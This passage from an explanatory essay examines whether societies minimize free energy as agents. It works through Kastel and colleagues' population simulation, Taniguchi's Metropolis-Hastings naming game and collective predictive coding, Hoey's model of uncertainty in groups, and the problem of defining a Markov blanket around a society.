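In a commentary published with the article, Christopoulos and Hong propose testing the theory on people with more than one culture, and argue that it should treat individuals as active cultural agents rather than passive learners. Someone who bows to her grandparents and shakes hands at work has to learn each culture's expectations and infer which apply. One person's generative model can easily represent this, but it is harder to see how two cultures could each be an agent if they share that person.

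### A population that splits

In *Small steps for mankind*, Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023) simulate the weak claim in a population of 50 agents. They object to models in which ideas copy themselves like viruses, because people reinterpret what they hear. When two agents in the simulation talk, each infers the other's beliefs, and both sets of beliefs shift towards a shared version.

At the start, 49 agents accept a prevailing idea with varying conviction, and one firmly rejects it. Agents also choose whom to talk to, trading off confirming their beliefs against exploring the rest of the population. The population splits into groups, and the members of each group sustain its beliefs by choosing whom they talk to. Where the population settles depends sensitively on how precise the various parts of the agents' models are.

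Splitting into groups that talk only among themselves can lower everyone's surprise. Suppose half the population voices an idea in 90% of its remarks and the other half in 10%, and everyone expects others to talk as they do. A remark from someone's own side has an average surprise of 0.33 nats, and a remark from the other side 2.08. Under random mixing the average is 1.20, so everyone lowers their average surprise by talking only to their own side. Suppose also that an observer models the whole population as one speaker. The observer hears the idea in half of all remarks whether or not the two sides talk to each other, so the observer's average surprise stays at 0.69.

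Kastel and colleagues describe the result of many such conversations as collective free energy minimization. In this example, the description fits the summed free energy but not the free energy of a single model of the population. Their title also refers to cumulative culture, which usually means a culture accumulates useful knowledge or skills. They deliberately left the content of the dissenting idea unspecified, so it could be just disagreement with the status quo. A simulation like this can show an idea spreading or surviving, but not knowledge or skills improving over generations.

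### A game that combines two views

Tadahiro Taniguchi, a robotics researcher, and his collaborators have given the strong claim its most detailed mathematical form. Their collective predictive coding hypothesis holds that a community jointly infers the structure of the world by creating and revising a language. The hypothesis is based on a result about two agents, which Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) prove in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*.

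Ana and Ben look at the same object from different sides, and neither can see what the other sees. The pair's generative model contains one hidden variable, the object's name w, which explains both Ana's perception z_A and Ben's perception z_B. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | z_A, z_B) ∝ P(w) P(z_A | w) P(z_B | w)

Neither of them can calculate this, since each knows only one of the perceptions. In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, they don't need to. Ana proposes a name w* by drawing it at random from her own posterior, which is proportional to P(w) P(z_A | w). Ben currently uses the name w, and he switches to w* with probability

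r = min( 1 , P(z_B | w*) / P(z_B | w) )

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of sampling, shows why this works. The algorithm accepts a proposal with a probability equal to the following product, or with certainty if the product exceeds one:

[ P(w*) P(z_A | w*) P(z_B | w*) / P(w) P(z_A | w) P(z_B | w) ] × [ P(w) P(z_A | w) / P(w*) P(z_A | w*) ]

The left bracket compares the two names under the pair's posterior. The right bracket corrects for Ana's tendency to propose some names more often than others. Ana's terms and the prior cancel, leaving Ben's ratio. Ben therefore decides using only his own beliefs, but over many exchanges his names are samples from the posterior given both views.

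Suppose the names are "cup" and "bowl", equally probable beforehand. What Ana sees has a probability of 0.8 if the object is a cup and 0.2 if it is a bowl. What Ben sees has a probability of 0.3 if it is a cup and 0.6 if it is a bowl. Ana's evidence favours "cup" by 4 to 1 and Ben's favours "bowl" by 2 to 1, so the pair's posterior favours "cup" by 2 to 1. Ana says "cup" 80% of the time, and if Ben is using "bowl", he accepts half of those proposals. If he is using "cup" and hears "bowl", he always accepts. So in each exchange he switches from "bowl" to "cup" with probability 0.4 and back with probability 0.2. In the long run he uses "cup" two thirds of the time, which matches the pair's posterior.

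### What the game requires

Ana has to choose names at random in proportion to her beliefs, as the spins sampled from theirs. If she always said "cup", Ben would soon adopt that name and keep it. Ana and Ben also need the same prior over names, and the game assumes joint attention, meaning that they both know which object they are talking about.

As with pooled beliefs, their views must provide independent evidence, or the game counts the same clue twice. If they do, repetition does no harm, because Ben replaces one name with another and stays at 2 to 1 on average however long they talk.

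The guarantee is clearest when perceptions and categories stay fixed during the exchange. In the full game, each agent also revises them after every round, using the name it currently holds. The pair's model has only one name for each object, so the match is not exact while the agents hold different names.

Larger groups need a more complicated procedure. In *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023), Inukai and colleagues use a game among all the agents but one as the speaker, and the remaining agent listens. That inner game contains a smaller game, and so on down to two agents. If every level ran for ten rounds, five agents would need 10,000 exchanges to name one object. A real community would have to use an approximation that takes far fewer exchanges.

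### Simulated agents and human players

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues tested the game with two agents that learned categories from images without being told the right answers. One agent saw each image upright and the other saw it rotated. The researchers compared these agents with agents that always accepted each other's names for the images, agents that didn't communicate, and a central program with direct access to both agents' perceptions. In the table, category accuracy is near 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect grouping.

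| Rule | Digits: accuracy of the two agents | Digits: agreement on names | Fruit: accuracy of the two agents | Fruit: agreement on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78 and 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76 and 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Always accept | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65 and 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64 and 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Central program | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

The naming game, in which agents could refuse a name, did about as well as the central program. With the fruit, agents that accepted every name did worse than agents that never talked, presumably because they adopted each other's early mistakes.

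Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues tested whether people refuse names as the theory predicts (*Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, 2023). They had pairs of people name objects and compared each acceptance with the probability from the formula. People's decisions were broadly consistent with the formula.

*Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* describes a similar experiment in which 69 people each played a naming game with a computer. Each pair used three labels to name ten images of notched circles over 20 rounds. The person saw each circle's brightness, notch angle and size, and the computer received its brightness and two other colour values. The computer either used the acceptance rule, accepted every name or rejected every name. The researchers measured how closely the computer's final names matched the posterior given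 both players' information, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Computer's rule | People | Match for the computer | Match for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rule | 26 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Always accept | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Always reject | 23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

For the computer, the acceptance rule clearly beat constant rejection, but its advantage over constant acceptance was not statistically significant. None of the differences between the people were significant either. The experiment shows that using a partner's views helps, but not that the acceptance rule is needed. Both players also knew the brightness, so the model that treats their views as independent counts that clue twice, as does the posterior used as the standard.

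People accepted names more often when the formula gave a higher probability. According to the fitted line, they accepted about 20% of names when the formula gave zero and about 85% when it gave one. Some of this relationship may be trivial, because the formula gives exactly one whenever the computer proposes the name a person already uses, and accepting that name changes nothing. A sharper test would include only proposals that differed from the person's current name.

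### Individual terms and a collective term

The naming game shows how a pair can sample from a joint posterior. To call this minimizing the pair's free energy, someone has to write that free energy down. Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024) do so in *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*. They divide it into three parts:

group free energy = Σ (member's prediction error) + Σ (mismatch between member's perception and the shared name) + collective term

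The first two parts are sums over members, but the collective term depends on the group's distribution over names as a whole. In *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026), Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa define this term as the divergence of that distribution from the prior over names.

The next table gives the terms for Ana and Ben when they must share one name. It leaves out the prediction errors because their perceptions are taken as given. The figures are rounded.

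| How often the shared name is "cup" | Ana's mismatch | Ben's mismatch | Collective term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, as Ben's evidence suggests | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 1.95 |
| 67%, as in the naming game | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
| 80%, as Ana's evidence suggests | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 1.76 |

The total is lowest for the naming game, as it should be. Moving from the top row to the middle row lowers the total by 0.23 but raises Ben's mismatch by the same amount, so the group's free energy and Ben's part of it conflict. If each kept a private name, their mismatches would be 0.50 and 0.74, and each name would fit its owner's views better than the shared one does. In the image simulations, agents gained better categories in return for sharing names, and people also gain by being understood, which this calculation leaves out.

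Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues interpret the collective term as favouring names that all members infer consistently. But the term is smallest when the name is most uncertain. If two names were equally probable before inference, the term would be zero when each was still at 50% afterwards. Agreement comes from the assumption that there is only one name to infer, which the modellers made when they joined two agents' models into one.

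The human–computer study instead defines the group's belief as the product of the members' separate beliefs, rescaled to add up to one. Taken literally, this definition doesn't fit the guarantee that free energy won't rise, which applies to the distribution of names in one agent's sequence of samples. Before Ana and Ben exchange a word, the product of their odds is already the correct 2 to 1. After a long game, each of them uses "cup" at odds of 2 to 1, so the product becomes 4 to 1.

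### Where the coupling comes from

Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa try to derive the shared name from something more basic, the fact that both agents are looking at the same object. If an object causes both perceptions, the perceptions will tend to match. They measure this with an interaction V, the logarithm of how much more probable a pair of perceptions is with a common object than with separate ones. For two agents,

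group free energy = F₁ + F₂ − (expected V)

where F₁ and F₂ are the agents' own free energies. The group's free energy and the summed free energy therefore differ by exactly the interaction.

Suppose cups and bowls are equally common and each agent recognizes them correctly 90% of the time. A given pair of matching perceptions has a probability of 0.41 if the agents see the same object and 0.25 if they see separate objects, so V is 0.49. For mismatched perceptions, V is −1.02. Now suppose one agent sees a cup, while the other's own evidence favours "bowl" by 2.7 to 1. If the second agent settles on "cup" anyway, its own free energy rises by 1, but the group's falls by about 0.5. A member can thus lower the group's free energy by settling on a perception that its own evidence makes less likely, because its partner's perception is also evidence about the object.

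This derivation makes the strong claim less arbitrary, since the coupling follows from a fact about the world and not from an added reward for agreeing. The researchers acknowledge its limits. A single name discards whatever else the perceptions share, such as the fact that both agents see an unusually large cup. For more than two agents, they add up interactions between pairs instead of modelling one object that everyone sees. They don't explain how people come to know that they are attending to the same thing, and they call the shared variable only a candidate for a word until the agents have established it by interacting.

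### From two agents to a community

The paper on science extends the game to a research community. A scientist's data correspond to observations, hypotheses to perceptions, and published theories to names. An author proposes a theory, and reviewers accept or reject it based on how well it fits their own understanding. Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues argue that the community could approach the correct posterior even if individual scientists disagree or hold mistaken beliefs, and that the knowledge therefore belongs to the community.

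The paper also lists ways this can fail. The community can't reach a theory that no scientist would ever propose, however strong the evidence for it is. If one group or topic becomes too influential, the search concentrates on a few theories and converges slowly. Diversity helps with both problems. But the game samples the posterior under the members' models, so if every reviewer misreads a certain kind of measurement in the same way, the community will converge on the wrong answer, as Ana and Ben would if both mistook handles for spouts. The paper accepts that its framework doesn't necessarily lead to objective truth.

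No journal is known to work like the naming game in detail. To do so, its reviewers would have to compare each new theory with the one they hold and sometimes accept the worse one, with the right probability. The comparison is more useful for thinking about what peer review does than as evidence that science runs this algorithm. When Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues go from two agents to humanity, they present a "society-wide free energy principle" as speculation.

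A community that only names things also resembles the spins in that it infers but doesn't act. In *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026), the agreed symbol guides the choice of action. The agents aim for symbols that suit both of them, and the game samples from the product of their separate distributions. If each agent gave a symbol a probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the expected free energy the symbol would bring that agent, the most probable symbol would be the one with the lowest sum of the two agents' G. The agents would then tend to minimize that sum, even though each judged only by its own G.

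That would be a notable agreement between levels, but it depends on agents following the acceptance rule honestly. An agent that rejected every proposal would always act on its own symbol, and the rule gives a selfish agent no reason to follow it.

### Understanding the group and being understood

Hoey (2021), in *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups*, expresses the group's free energy as a trade-off that every member faces. Each agent's model has a spread, σ. A broad model allows for many kinds of behaviour, so the other members rarely surprise the agent, but the agent's own behaviour also varies more and is harder for the group to predict. Hoey argues that individuals favour simple models because they are easier to learn, while groups favour flexible ones because these make it easier to take in new members.

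In his example, the group's behaviour centres on 0 with a spread of 1, and the agent's centres on 1. His derivation omits some of the factors that make probabilities add up to one. With those restored and constants dropped, the costs are

agent's surprise at the group = 2/(3σ²) + ln σ

group's surprise at the agent = σ²/6

Their sum is lowest at σ = 1, so the corrected version still has the "sweet spot" that Hoey describes. He also considers weighting the first term a hundred times as heavily, because a newcomer has little influence on a large group. In his version, the best spread then rises to more than twice the group's own, but with the factors restored it rises only to 1.15 times.

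The sweet spot, where Hoey says the individual and the group are aligned, is a compromise in the terms used here. Above σ = 1.15, narrowing the model lowers both the agent's surprise at the group and the group's surprise at the agent. Below that point, it raises the first while still lowering the second. At σ = 1 the two effects balance, so neither surprise can fall without the other rising.

Hoey also identifies broad models with freedom and narrow ones with equality, and suggests that societies have to trade one for the other. His calculation doesn't test this political conjecture. It treats the rest of the group as one unchanging agent and leaves out outside forces, so the group has no environment to sense or act on. He also assumes that everyone belongs to a single group, although he points out that a student sitting with a friend in class belongs to two.

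### What a society's blanket would be

None of these models defines a boundary for a society. Collective predictive coding defines a group's free energy by joining its members' models, which doesn't require a boundary. But the strong claim that a society minimizes free energy as a single agent does require one, because an agent in active inference needs sensory and active states of its own.

A country's institutions don't form a Markov blanket around it, because the outside world also affects citizens directly. Embassies, weather stations and intelligence services could sense the outside world for the country, and armies, exporters and aid agencies could act on it. But a heatwave reaches every citizen without passing through these institutions, and a foreign film reaches anyone who watches it on a phone. Everyone affected in these ways would have to belong to the blanket, which would then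 include nearly the whole population and leave little inside it.

In de Vries's construction, the country's senses would instead be the outward-facing parts of all its citizens' senses. This works for cells that touch their neighbours on one side, but a person sees compatriots and foreigners with the same eyes. So whether a state of the retina belongs to the country's blanket would depend on who was in view.

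Turnover creates another problem, because Friston's construction assumes that a blanket consists of the same states over time. If a firm loses 15% of its remaining original staff each year, 44% of the original staff are left after five years and 20% after ten. De Vries also requires the group's own variables to change much more slowly than its members' beliefs do. If a firm's culture takes a decade to change, most of the people in its supposed blanket will have left before the culture has changed much.

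One solution is to define the states by roles. The post of customs officer persists when the officer retires, and if her successor responds to travellers in the same way, the statistics may hardly change. The blanket then belongs to an institution made of posts. We could infer even less about its members' free energies from its own, because the description no longer includes the people themselves.

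Overlapping groups are harder to accommodate because Friston's procedure assigns each state to a single particle, while a person can belong to a family, a firm, a church and a country. If two clubs have contact only through one person who belongs to both, that person could be part of the boundary between them. But if most members belong to both clubs, the boundary includes most of each club. Treating a person as an employee during the day and a parent in the evening would formally separate the groups, but what happens at work still affects how people behave at home.

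No published study seems to have measured a Markov blanket around a society. The closest attempt among models of moving groups identified a flock's boundary by counting matching headings, but did not test independence. A feasible study might use a research station in the Antarctic winter, when nobody arrives or leaves and a single radio operator handles all messages. The researchers would define the blanket states beforehand as the messages sent and received, plus the instruments and work that connect the crew to the ice outside. They would then test whether outside events still helped predict the crew's behaviour once the history of those states was known. If news from home predicted arguments at dinner even after they had accounted for every message, the proposed blanket would be incomplete.

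### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

Even a successful test might not show that the station's boundary was real in the way a cell membrane is. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term "Markov blanket" in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables that separates other variables in a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be an actual boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that such a boundary exists without further philosophical assumptions.

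For example, an economist might build a model in which foreign prices affect domestic prices only through trade. In this model, trade is a blanket between the country and the rest of the world. If the economist adds the money emigrants send home, trade alone is no longer a blanket, although the country hasn't changed. The blanket is a feature of the model, and its usefulness for calculation doesn't make it the country's boundary.

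Bruineberg and colleagues draw a related distinction between inference with a model and inference within a model. A scientist who uses a model to predict what a system will do is inferring with it. Saying that the system itself makes inferences is a further claim. The visitor who fitted a model to the heated room was inferring with it, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the room preferred 22 degrees.

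The article drew more than thirty commentaries. Ramstead's *The empire strikes back* (2022) criticizes the distinction between the two kinds of blanket and discusses the two kinds of inference from an instrumentalist point of view, which treats scientific models as tools rather than literal descriptions. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl argue mathematically that, under mild assumptions, an agent's history of sensing and acting separates it from its environment. Their argument helps with the statistical part of the objection but not the physical part.

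An instrumentalist can keep the strong claim that a society is an agent by taking it to mean only that modelling the society as one agent is useful. To defend this, they must show that the single-agent model predicts something better than a model of many interacting people does. It might do so for some purposes, such as predicting how a central bank will respond to inflation, and not for others. But an instrumentalist can't also appeal to the society's Markov blanket as proof that it has interests of its own.

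Physical boundaries can also differ from statistical ones. A border fence is a physical boundary but not a statistical one, because rumours cross it easily. The swinging beam that connects two pendulum clocks is a Markov blanket, but nobody would call it the edge of an agent.
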